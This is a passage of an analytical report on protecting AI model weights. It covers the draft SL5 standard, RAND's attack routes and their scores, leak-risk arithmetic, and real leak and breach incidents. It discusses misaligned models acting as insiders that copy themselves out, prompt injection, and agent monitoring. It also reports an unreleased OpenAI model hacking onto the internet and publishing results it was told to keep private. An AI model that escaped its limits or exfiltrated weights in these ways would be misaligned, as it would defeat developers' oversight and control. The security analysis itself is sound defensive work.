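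The draft SL5 standard treats a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider. Such a model may be misaligned, pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, or an outsider may have compromised it. The draft has no measures specifically against misaligned models yet, though Thiergart and colleagues say its defenses against states would also work against many of the actions a misaligned model might take.

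Vetting is little use for AI agents because it looks for things like criminal records and foreign contacts, which a program doesn't have. Bribes and threats don't work on an agent, but an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or code that it reads. If the agent follows them, the attacker gains whatever access the agent has. Transformer also warns that an employee, who might not be on the access list, could get a well-behaved model to hand over its own weights.

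The draft proposes holding all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it for hidden instructions, and having people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

The formula for the risk of a leak gives misleading answers if *n* includes agents. If 100 people each independently have a 2% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. But if 100 agents run the same model, a trick that works on one is likely to work on the others. If an attacker has a 2% chance of finding such a trick, the risk is about 2% whether the company has 100 agents or ten, though an attacker who succeeds can use all of them. Reducing the number of agents therefore lowers the risk much less than reducing what each one can access. It still helps a little, because fewer agents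 read less outside text and give the attacker fewer chances to try.

The same similarity weakens two-party authorization. If one agent asks to copy a checkpoint and another agent running the same model reviews the request, whatever fooled the first may fool the second. A person, or at least a different model, should give the second approval.

People can't review everything that agents do. On Anthropic's platform, a monitoring program screens every action before it runs. Mint reports that the program analyzed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to at least 21,000 actions. A person who spent one second on each decision would need more than 30 years to check them all. A second program examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human. Many of the blocked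 actions may have been harmless mistakes, so the block rate doesn't measure how often agents tried to do something dangerous.

A company can avoid much of this problem by not giving agents direct access to the weights. In the SL5 draft, agents run their experiments outside the Weight Enclave, in confined environments with few privileges, and nobody may program interactively inside the enclave. At lower security levels, companies need precise rules for what each agent may open. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked permission rules for agents third in importance, one place above confidential computing.

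An agent can also reach more than its permissions allow. Transformer reports that an unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way onto the internet and published test results the company had told it to keep private.

### A register of copies

Supporters of the original proposal have a good reply to all this, which is that Nevo's first step is to centralize the copies, not to shorten the list of people. A company that has found its copies could keep a register showing where each one is, who runs the machines, which people and programs can reach it, and when someone should delete it. A hypothetical company with 20 authorized employees might find the following:

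| Copies | Number | Who else might reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Master file and backup | 2 | Administrators of the storage system |
| Stored files at ten cloud sites | 10 | The cloud companies' administrators and technicians |
| Serving copies | 100 | The same people, and the software that loads and restarts the model |
| Research variants | 30 | AI agents that run experiments |

If this company reported only that 20 people had access, it would leave out the last column. With the register, it could delete old variants, remove agents' permissions and ask its hosts about their staff.

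In a related case, Anthropic says that introducing limits on outgoing data forced it to understand how data leaves its internal systems, which also improved its ability to detect attacks. This is the company's own account, but it makes sense, since nobody can set a limit on a connection without knowing that the connection exists.

However, a register is useful only if its information is reliable, and Habryka doubts that Anthropic could confirm the physical layout of a host's machines or the accuracy of its access logs. Confidential computing could also help with this. If the developer's server releases the key to the weights only to registered chips, each release creates an entry, and unregistered copies stay encrypted. This depends on the same chip protections that the SL5 draft found incomplete.

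### Keeping the weights at a few sites

A company could also reduce the number of places it has to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data center and then monitoring that data center closely. The paper is about governments that want to check how a rival uses its models. They need to know about every running copy, and so does an AI company that wants to protect its weights.

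Serving customers from one site seems practical in some ways. The 100 groups in the earlier example use 1,600 chips, and a single large cluster can have 100,000. A message can cross the United States and return in less than a tenth of a second, so chatbot users would hardly notice the distance. The main drawbacks are commercial. Some customers insist that their data stay in their own country, and a developer that sells through three cloud companies may need at least one site with each. The developer would also want a second site in case a fire or an attack disabled the first.

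Training is much harder to confine. A developer that trains one model at several sites usually puts a full copy of the weights at each. Each site processes different text and calculates how the weights should change, and the sites then exchange these changes to keep their copies identical. For a model with one trillion weights, each exchange is about 1 terabyte at one byte per change. If the sites exchange changes every ten seconds, they need a connection of 800 gigabits per second.

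Researchers have found ways to let sites work separately for longer between exchanges. If the sites exchange data every 500 steps and each step takes ten seconds, the connection would have to carry 1 terabyte every 83 minutes, or about 1.6 gigabits per second. Each exchange is still about as large as the weights file, so a connection fast enough for this kind of training is also fast enough for someone to steal the model in less than an hour and a half. An output cap low enough to prevent the theft would also prevent the training.

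Scher and Thiergart propose using this fact to stop forbidden training runs. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but an outside connection only fast enough to carry the text of a model's answers. At 10,000 tokens per second for every 16 chips, that is 160 kilobytes per second. Sending 1 terabyte would take about 72 days. This is far too slow for training across sites, and it would give a company that long to notice a theft.

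The SL5 draft offers a speculative alternative, which is to carry the changes between sites on encrypted drives once a day. Sites with a fast connection exchange changes 8,640 times a day. The daily exchange might still suit some reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, because generating the practice attempts takes up much of the computing and needs little contact between sites. But most sites would be generating those attempts with weights up to a day old.

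Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether the ban on network links between enclaves has to be this strict. They ask whether several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance connection from the most capable states. The draft already requires two such devices, from different suppliers, for connections between ordinary secured offices, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the data. If experts came to trust the same arrangement for the weights, a developer could train across sites, but it would have to give up the cap on those connections and rely on encryption alone.

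## How many attack routes the measure closes

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), lists 38 attack routes for stealing a model, in nine categories. They included a route if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for attacks that never became public. The list lets readers check the arguments about people, interfaces and copies one attack at a time.

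This report sorts the routes below by whether an attacker who relies on each one would find fewer useful targets after a company kept fewer copies, let fewer people read them and narrowed the interfaces. RAND's team didn't examine which routes these steps close. The measure narrows a route directly if most of the targets disappear, and in part if some disappear but the attacker can still reach the weights through others. It leaves a route open if the route works about as well as before.

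| RAND's category | Narrowed directly | Narrowed in part | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific attacks | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical access | 0 | 2 | 5 |
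| Supply chain | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Human intelligence | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **7** | **9** | **22** |

How much the measure helps depends on which of the 38 routes a given attacker can use, because an attacker needs only one that works. Narrowing 16 of them therefore doesn't make a company 42% safer. Nevo and colleagues also warn that extra spending on one category doesn't make up for gaps in another.

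The RAND team's experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each attacker class, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). A score of 1 means a single attacker has at most a 20% chance of success against a single target. Each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means a chance of more than 80%. The tables below give each route's five scores in order from OC1 to OC5.

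### Routes the measure narrows directly

| Route | Scores, OC1 to OC5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as fake login pages | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | Fewer accounts are worth stealing |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | Fewer accounts mean fewer weak passwords |
| Credentials left exposed | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | Fewer people hold keys they could leave in a note or a code file |
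| Less secure extra copies | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 | The company deletes them or brings them under central control |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Fewer people have anything to sell |
| Extortion | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Fewer people could obey a threat by copying the file |
| Planted job candidates | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | Fewer jobs come with access |

The measure comes closest to eliminating the route through extra copies, since no attacker can use a copy that no longer exists.

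The measure narrows the other six routes but does not close them. One example is guessing passwords. Nevo and colleagues cite an estimate that 6% of all passwords are among the 1,000 most common. If a company had no password rules, the chance that at least one authorized person used one of these would be about 95% with 50 people and 71% with 20. Banning common passwords and requiring a hardware security key would do far more against this route than reducing the number of authorized people from 50 to 20.

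### Routes it narrows in part

| Route | Scores, OC1 to OC5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in software that nobody updated | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | Fewer authorized people have computers that could be out of date, but the servers could be too |
| Expanding access from an ordinary account | 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 | Fewer accounts lead to the weights, but administrators' accounts remain |
| Wrong settings | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | The company has fewer systems to set up, but can still make a mistake in one |
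| Less secure ways to log in | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Fewer accounts need password recovery, but the central system may keep an emergency login |
| Prompts that make a model run harmful code | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | The company can run such code away from the weights, but users still send prompts |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | The weights travel less often, but serving sites still need them |
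| Infected USB sticks and similar devices | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | The finder is less likely to have access, but the attacker still gets into the network |
| Staff devices outside the office | 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 | Fewer laptops lead to the weights, but their owners still travel |
| Vendors with access | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Most vendors can lose access, but cloud hosts still run serving copies |

Each computer's owner can fall behind on updates separately, so a shorter list of authorized people lowers the chance that at least one of them is behind. But a flaw that nobody has fixed is present on every computer, whether there are 50 or 500, so unknown flaws are in the next table.

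An attacker who starts from an ordinary account can look for people whose access the company overlooked. Experts told Nevo and colleagues that even well-protected systems may give a few people "break glass" access to all the relevant keys, for emergencies or legal compliance. These people may work in operations or the legal department, and some know little about technology. A company that counted only its researchers would miss them. RAND's SL5 benchmark solves this by having no spare keys, so if the company loses the key, it loses the data for good.

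### Routes it leaves open

| Route | Scores, OC1 to OC5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws without a full fix | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Every computer that runs the software has the flaw |
| Individual unknown flaws (zero-days) | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | One server or authorized user is enough |
| Unknown flaws in large numbers | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | The attacker can break several defenses in a row |
| Weak encryption or login methods | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | The attacker needs nobody's help |
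| Deliberate backdoors in the access system | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | A backdoor bypasses the access list |
| Code flaws in the access system | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | The attacker may be able to add a name to the list |
| Stolen secrets that underpin a protocol | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | The attacker can forge credentials |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 | This software has to run next to the weights |
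| Tampering with machine-learning supplies | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | The company installs the harmful part itself |
| Model extraction | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | The attacker uses answers that any customer can get |
| Distillation | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | The attacker trains an imitation on those answers |
| Reaching isolated networks | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 | Staff still carry some data in and out |
| Side channels | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | Chips give off signals no matter who has access |
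| Direct physical access | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 | Cleaners and repair staff can get near machines without permission to read the weights |
| Defeating electronic locks and cameras | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | The attacker targets the building, not the staff |
| Breaking into protected hardware | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | One device with a full copy is enough |
| Armed break-in | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 | Any one site will do |
| Military takeover | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | Soldiers can seize a whole site |
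| Tampering with services and equipment | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | The company still buys chips, cables and office software |
| Tampering with third-party code | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | The systems that hold the weights still depend on such code |
| Leverage over the company | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | An investor can press executives to grant access |
| Access that executives approve | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | Executives decide who is on the list |

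A single unknown flaw costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million on the markets that Nevo and colleagues describe. Some states can get many without buying them. According to the same report, Chinese law requires people who find a flaw to tell the state before telling the company that could fix it. An attacker with two unknown flaws may get through one defense but not the next, while an attacker with 50 can also defeat the monitoring software.

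Centralizing the weights makes the four attacks on the access system more rewarding, because a flaw in the one system guarding the weights exposes every copy, rather than only some of the copies spread over several systems.

Side channels are signals that a machine gives off as it works, such as its power use or the sound of its parts. They are probably too slow to carry a terabyte of weights, but an attacker may need only the key that decrypts the weights. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in about four minutes. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted file.

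Some of these classifications are debatable. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, code with access to the weights should use as little outside software as possible. Following this strictly would also narrow the routes through machine-learning software and third-party code. But Nevo and colleagues judge that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other code, so these routes count as open here.

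In a separate table of security controls, RAND gives access limits more credit. It lists restricting the weights to authorized staff among the controls that reduce both model extraction and supply-chain attacks. The restriction can stop an outsider from opening or altering the stored file, but it does nothing about a chip that arrives with a backdoor or a customer who extracts the model by sending it millions of questions. RAND is generous with other controls too. It lists regular backups in secure locations as a protection against model theft, although every backup is another copy to guard.

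### What each step contributes

No single step narrows all 16 attack routes. Giving fewer people access at least partly narrows ten of them, using narrower interfaces does so for nine, and keeping fewer copies does so for five.

| Step | Narrows directly | Narrows in part |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Extra copies | Wrong settings, less secure logins, eavesdropping, vendors |
| Fewer people | Social engineering, passwords, exposed credentials, bribes, extortion, planted candidates | Out-of-date software, expanding access, USB sticks, devices outside the office |
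| Narrower interfaces | The same six routes through people and accounts | Harmful prompts, expanding access, vendors |

A company that only cuts its access list to 20 people may still have a forgotten backup of the weights on a poorly protected server. If it only centralizes the copies, 500 people may still be able to read the weights.

Giving fewer people access and narrowing the interfaces both reduce the number of accounts that can copy the weights, so the two measures overlap. A narrow interface also limits the damage when someone's permissions are broader than the company thought.

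Narrow interfaces can also slow the removal of stolen weights, a benefit the sorting doesn't show because most of RAND's routes describe how an attacker gets in. A cap on output that covers every connection, as at SL4, would slow a theft through 12 of the 22 open routes. These are the three kinds of software flaw, the four attacks on the access system, side channels, and the four routes through machine-learning software, equipment and third-party code. This assumes the cap is in hardware, and such a cap protects a public service much less.

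The measure would do little about the other ten routes. In five of them, the thief gets physical access to the machines and could leave with a drive. Data can leave an isolated network on a USB stick. Extraction and distillation use answers that the company sends out on purpose. Executives who approve someone's access can also approve an exception to the cap.

### Which attackers lose their easiest routes

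The next table shows how many routes give each class at least a 40% chance of success, which means a score of 3 or more.

| Attackers | Narrowed directly | Narrowed in part | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| OC4: standard state operations | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 7 | 9 | 20 |

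The measure removes or narrows all the best attack routes for amateurs and opportunistic professionals and leaves them no good alternative. But a company doesn't need to limit access to 20 people to stop them. Installing software updates promptly and using hardware security keys deals with much of the same danger and barely affects research.

The number of routes the measure closes depends on whether the attacker is an insider or a crime syndicate. RAND puts both in OC3 and scores each attack for whichever member of the class is best at it. An angry employee probably can't buy an unknown flaw or tamper with a supplier's product, so taking away her ability to copy the weights removes her easiest route and may leave her with none. A crime syndicate that fails to recruit an employee still has five routes, each with a 60% to 80% chance of success: unknown flaws, flaws in machine-learning software,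 and tampering with machine-learning supplies, equipment or third-party code.

Against states, the measure mostly shifts effort to other attack routes. A standard state operation has four open routes with scores of 5, and a top-priority operation has ten. Nevo and colleagues say that eight routes are probably infeasible for every class below OC4 but feasible for states, although by their own scores the number is nine. The measure narrows only one of those nine, the planting of job candidates.

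A state may lose little by switching routes. Nevo and colleagues point out that a state that already has a software flaw can use it again for much less than the flaw's price, the figure commonly used to estimate an attack's difficulty (for example, $500,000 for a flaw in the Chrome browser). The main drawback is the risk that someone discovers and fixes the flaw, making it useless against other targets. The state would not have run that risk if it could simply have bribed an employee, so the measure still makes the theft somewhat less attractive.

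A state could also try to steal research ideas instead of the weights. RAND's later report on such ideas lists 44 routes to them, again in nine categories. Limiting copies of the weights leaves most of those ideas as exposed as before.

The scores are too rough to support finer comparisons. They assume that the target is an average technology company with only SL1 defenses, so they reflect the danger before the company acts. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't take them, so multiplying the scores would not give a total chance of theft. The experts also agreed much more about attackers up to OC3 than about states, and their answers varied widely on human intelligence, where the measure narrows three of the five routes.

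The scores also date from 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven routes (the five AI-specific ones, social engineering and password cracking) as likely to change very quickly. Since then, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, so weaker attackers with such agents may now be able to find software flaws that only skilled teams could find before. This would make the measure less valuable, because the measure leaves open most routes that rely on software flaws.

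### When further cuts stop paying

The simple leak formula covers only routes that depend on the number of people. Let *q* be the chance that an attacker gets the weights some other way, for instance through a tampered chip. If the two kinds of theft are independent, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

As before, *p* is each person's chance of causing a leak and *n* is the number of people with access. With *q* at 30% and *p* at 0.1%, a company that cuts access from 500 people to 50 lowers its total risk from 58% to 33%. Cutting further to 20 people lowers the risk only to 31%, and it would still be 30% if nobody had access. These values of *q* are invented, and the table shows how much the total risk depends on them.

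| Risk from other routes (*q*) | 500 people | 50 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 10% | 7% |
| 30% | 58% | 33% | 31% |
| 80% | 88% | 81% | 80% |

The top row might describe a company that worries mainly about its own staff, and the bottom row one that is a priority target for a capable state. A short access list helps the first company a great deal, but removing 480 people's access lowers the second company's risk by only 8 percentage points.

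With *q* at 30%, removing one person lowers the total risk by about 0.07 percentage points whether 50 or 20 people remain, so removals don't become less effective as the list gets shorter. Going from 50 to 20 achieves little because it removes only 30 people. Later removals disrupt the company's work more, since a sensible company starts with the people who need access least.

A company can estimate where to stop. When the list is short, removing one more person is worth about

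(1 − *q*) × *p* × loss from a theft.

If *p* and *q* are yearly chances and a theft would cost $1 billion, the benefit is 0.7 × 0.1% × $1 billion, or $700,000 a year. The researcher in the earlier break-even calculation lost $50,000 worth of working time a year, so removing her access is clearly worthwhile. If *p* is only 0.01%, the benefit falls to $70,000, which is close to the value of her lost time. For an engineer who repairs training runs, removing access may not be worthwhile even at 0.1%. In the same calculation, a day of idle chips cost $4.8 million, so removing her access would lose money if it caused one extra idle day every six years.

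At that point, the company should probably work on the other routes instead. With 50 people on the list, lowering *q* from 30% to 28% reduces the total risk about as much as removing 30 of them.

### Hardening what remains

Supporters of the measure have good reason to object that the formula treats *q* as fixed. RAND's account of SL4 says a company should shrink its attack surface until people can harden, review, monitor and test all the parts that matter, often by hand. Nevo and colleagues quote Mark Dowd, who has lectured on how to find bugs, as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". On this view, fewer copies and simpler interfaces leave so little software near the weights that a security team can search it properly, although they don't close the routes through software flaws.

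Suppose cutting the list to 50 people and simplifying the interfaces lets the team halve *q* from 30% to 15%. The total risk then falls from 58% to 19%, whereas it would fall only to 33% if *q* stayed at 30%. That 14-point difference is seven times the reduction from cutting the list further, from 50 people to 20.

SL4 requires monitoring that matches every communication with the weights to one of a small set of well-understood uses and raises an alert for anything else. Staff could investigate each alert if 20 people used a few simple functions, but the alerts would be useless if 500 people ran whatever code they liked, because unusual activity would be normal. The RAND team says such thorough monitoring may not be feasible across all of a company's systems, which is a reason to keep the weights on only a few of them.

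Fewer copies also make decoys more informative. A security team can put a fake weights file on a server that no employee has any reason to use and wait for someone to open it. If researchers keep copies in many places, the person who opens it may just be looking for a checkpoint, but if everyone knows that the weights are in one system, opening it is much more suspicious. Many experts think decoys are ineffective, though, so this is a small benefit.

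RAND presents the hardening argument as a design principle and doesn't measure how far *q* falls. The argument is most convincing for software the company writes itself, such as the interface to the weights. It is weaker for the supply-chain routes, which are among the easiest for a state to use. SL4 calls for auditing the source code in all the hardware the company uses, and Nevo and colleagues describe network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap. The company needs those parts to run a large model, even if it reduces the number of authorized people.

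## What known leaks and break-ins show

RAND's list of attack routes is based partly on what experts thought attackers could do. Known incidents are a more direct test of whether fewer people with access, fewer copies or narrower interfaces would have helped. The last column of the table covers only the effect of such limits on the weights, not of better security in general.

| Incident | What outsiders got | Would limits on the weights have changed it? |
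|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | The full weights | Yes |
| A Mistral model, 2024 | Compressed weights | Yes |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Access to incomplete weights of some customers | Possibly |
| Google engineer, 2022–23 | Documents about data centers | No |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | Unknown | No |
| OpenAI's staff chat, 2023 | Details about GPT-4 | No |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | Entry to the code repository | No |
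| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Staff messages, salaries, business contacts | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model | No, but the intruders only reached an interface |

### Weights that leaked from outside recipients

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It sent the files to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them over BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop in a 4-bit version, and a Stanford group had trained that model to follow instructions for less than $600.

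Every researcher approved to use Llama had a complete copy on a computer that Meta didn't control. If there were 1,000 of them and each had an independent 0.1% chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. A narrow interface would have prevented this leak, because the researchers would have had nothing to upload. But it would also have kept them from changing the model freely on their own machines, which many wanted to do. Meta doesn't seem to have considered the leak serious, since five months later it let the public download the next version, Llama 2.

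The French company Mistral lost a model in a similar way. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model with 70 billion weights, under the name Miqu, to the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. The largest uploaded version was compressed to about 5 bits per weight, or roughly 50 gigabytes, and other users soon built new models on it, so RAND's warning that a thief may be content with a compressed copy seems realistic. Mistral had marked the customer's copy so that it could recognize it, which may help to trace a leak but can't reverse one.

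Limiting how many of Mistral's own staff had access would not have prevented its leak, because the person who leaked the model worked for a customer. The same is probably true of LLaMA, though nobody has publicly identified who leaked it. Both cases support reducing the number of copies, including those that customers and partners hold. They are weaker evidence of how a company's most closely guarded model might leak, since both developers had chosen to share the files outside the company.

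### Whether anyone has stolen a developer's weights

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks don't contradict this if "theft" means taking weights from a company that was trying to keep them in-house.

An incident at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for other businesses, has since made the statement less certain. On November 10, 2026, the company confirmed that intruders had accessed some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report. On October 6, Fireworks had noticed someone misusing internal credentials, but at first it found no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models. On October 24, intruders used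 a security breach at one of Fireworks' cloud suppliers to enter the company's development machines and run their own programs there.

"Incomplete" could mean a few pieces of a large file, which might be useless, or the small set of changes that fine-tuning makes to a public model, which would be all a thief needs to rebuild the customer's version. Access doesn't prove that anyone copied the files. The attackers may not have been looking for weights, since 林 links the incident to criminals who resell stolen access to language models. This fraud can cost a victim up to $100,000 a day.

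Fireworks responded by replacing credentials, removing privileges that accounts didn't need and tightening access to its storage. Doing so earlier might have limited the damage, although intruders who breach a supplier can bypass a company's own access list. Its customers could also have chosen not to place a copy with an outside host. The known facts don't show that anyone has stolen a complete model from a leading developer, but intruders have now reached privately held weights.

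Rivals can also obtain much of a model's ability without its weights. In September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) said that six AI companies based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation needs only a model's answers, and a rival that can learn enough from them has less need to steal the weights. This may be one reason why no theft of a leading model has come to light.

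### Insiders at Google and OpenAI

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, NDTV reports. Ding had joined Google in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centers. The indictment alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. The Justice Department said he was secretly affiliating himself with Chinese AI companies during this time.

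Ding's job gave him access to the kind of information he stole, so he might well have kept that access even if Google had limited it to fewer people. Google could have asked whether he needed all 500 files, but an engineer who builds data center software has to read many documents on the subject.

An output cap would hardly have slowed him. If he took 3,000 pages of 3,000 characters each, the total was about 9 megabytes, or an average of 2.4 bits per second over the period in the indictment. A 1-terabyte model is more than 100,000 times as large, so the case is poor evidence against using caps to protect weights.

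The Ding case raises a doubt about relying on colleagues to notice a spy. HuffPost reports that Ding worked in China for months while another Google employee scanned his badge at an office entrance to hide his absence. The colleague may have thought this was a harmless favor, but two-party authorization would give little protection if the second person did similar favors. Monitoring eventually worked, as Google caught on when Ding transferred a batch of files to a personal account from China.

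The OpenAI case is more recent, and no court has ruled on the allegations. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an engineer with using or attempting to use a device to intercept conversations. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* says staff found an encrypted recorder behind the television in an executive conference room on September 30. Prosecutors believe it had been there for about two days. They say that cameras showed the engineer entering the room on October 5 and checking behind the television, and that security staff found a similar device in his bag later that day. OpenAI reported the discovery to the FBI and dismissed him, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*.

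According to NDTV, the engineer was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. That would fit Nevo's description of how recruitment works. But National Herald notes that the complaint doesn't establish any role for the Saudi government, and that the authorities haven't publicly shown that a recording reached a foreign state.

If the allegations are true, allowing fewer people into the room would not have helped, because the engineer already wasn't allowed in. OpenAI had a rule, but apparently nothing at the door enforced it. A similar gap can exist with weights when an access list names 20 people but the storage system also accepts requests from others.

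A court filing also says that the engineer used an AI tool made for OpenAI's employees to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Broad permissions are more dangerous when a tool can search a company's documents for anyone who asks. Similarly, NDTV reports that OpenAI's shared code repository was once so dense that it may have deterred some attackers, but that AI agents can now search it for them.

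AI companies expect more insider cases. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has warned investors about people applying for jobs under false identities and outsiders pressing employees for sensitive data. Companies planning to sell shares routinely disclose long lists of risks, so the warning doesn't show how common such attempts are.

### Break-ins at OpenAI

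In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. According to NDTV, OpenAI says the intruder reached only channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, that were open to the whole company. Any employee's account would therefore have been enough for the attack. Giving fewer people access to the weights would not have changed the result, but keeping technical discussions in smaller chat groups might have.

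The public first heard of this intrusion in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it. Inside the company, the intrusion added to an existing dispute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, had written a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about how easily China could infiltrate the company, and he shared it with some board members after the hack.

Three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got further in July 2026, under a program in which OpenAI pays people to report flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* describes how they started by uploading a specially made image as a profile picture on OpenAI's public discussion forum. The image crashed the forum's outdated image software in a way that let them run their own code on its server. There they collected session tokens, which prove to a website that a user has already logged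 in.

A flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on system, where one login opens several services, let intruders use login tokens on other services. They took over employees' accounts for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One Codex account was connected to the company's private code, and the intruders used it to submit a proposed change as proof of their access.

The break-in took less than 72 hours and under $3,000 worth of AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* adds that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 failed to build a working exploit, but Opus 5, released the day before the breach, helped the researchers build one. OpenAI fixed its side of the problem in about 14 hours and paid the researchers $6,500.

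Hacktron stopped there and says it neither studied nor downloaded the source code. OpenAI says the shared repository doesn't hold the weights. Still, the attack shows how a short list of authorized people helps against outsiders, because Hacktron could only use the accounts of people who had signed in through the forum. Suppose attackers take over ten accounts at random in a company of 5,000 people. If 500 employees can read the weights, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten accounts has access. If only 20 can, the chance is 4%.

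An attacker who can choose targets, or who stays long enough to move from one account to another, will do better than that. Hacktron's proposed change also shows that a short access list has to cover the people and agents who can change code that runs next to the weights.

### Anthropic's suppliers and contractors

In October 2026 the startup Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. It got in through flaws in third-party business software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights, and that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral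 reported it.

TechRadar says Cathedral's human researchers had tried for several days without success before its AI agents found a way in. An Anthropic representative explains the delay differently in UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, saying Cathedral spent those days trying to get into Anthropic's own software before it turned to products from Anthropic's suppliers. The AI agents may have made the difference, Anthropic's own systems may have been harder to enter than the software it buys, or both.

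Each company has a reason to prefer its own account of events. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and businesses. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. According to Infobae, he said Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

Giving fewer people access to the weights would not have kept Cathedral out of the sales software. Separating that software from the machines that hold the weights may have limited how far Cathedral could get, but no public evidence shows that it tried to reach the weights.

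The Mythos incident in April 2026 was different because the intruders reached a model. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorized users got into Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. This happened the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which released the model to a limited group.

Nothing in that account suggests that the users obtained the weights. If they only had an interface, Anthropic could end their access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. Ending access would help less if people could do harm with the model in a few hours. To prevent that, Anthropic would have needed fewer contractor accounts or better checks on who was using them.

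Anthropic has also leaked information twice by accident. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March 2026 a misconfigured content management system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and that the company later exposed source code for its programming tool Claude Code. Neither leak involved weights, but keeping weights on fewer servers reduces the number of settings that could be misconfigured.

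### How much these cases can prove

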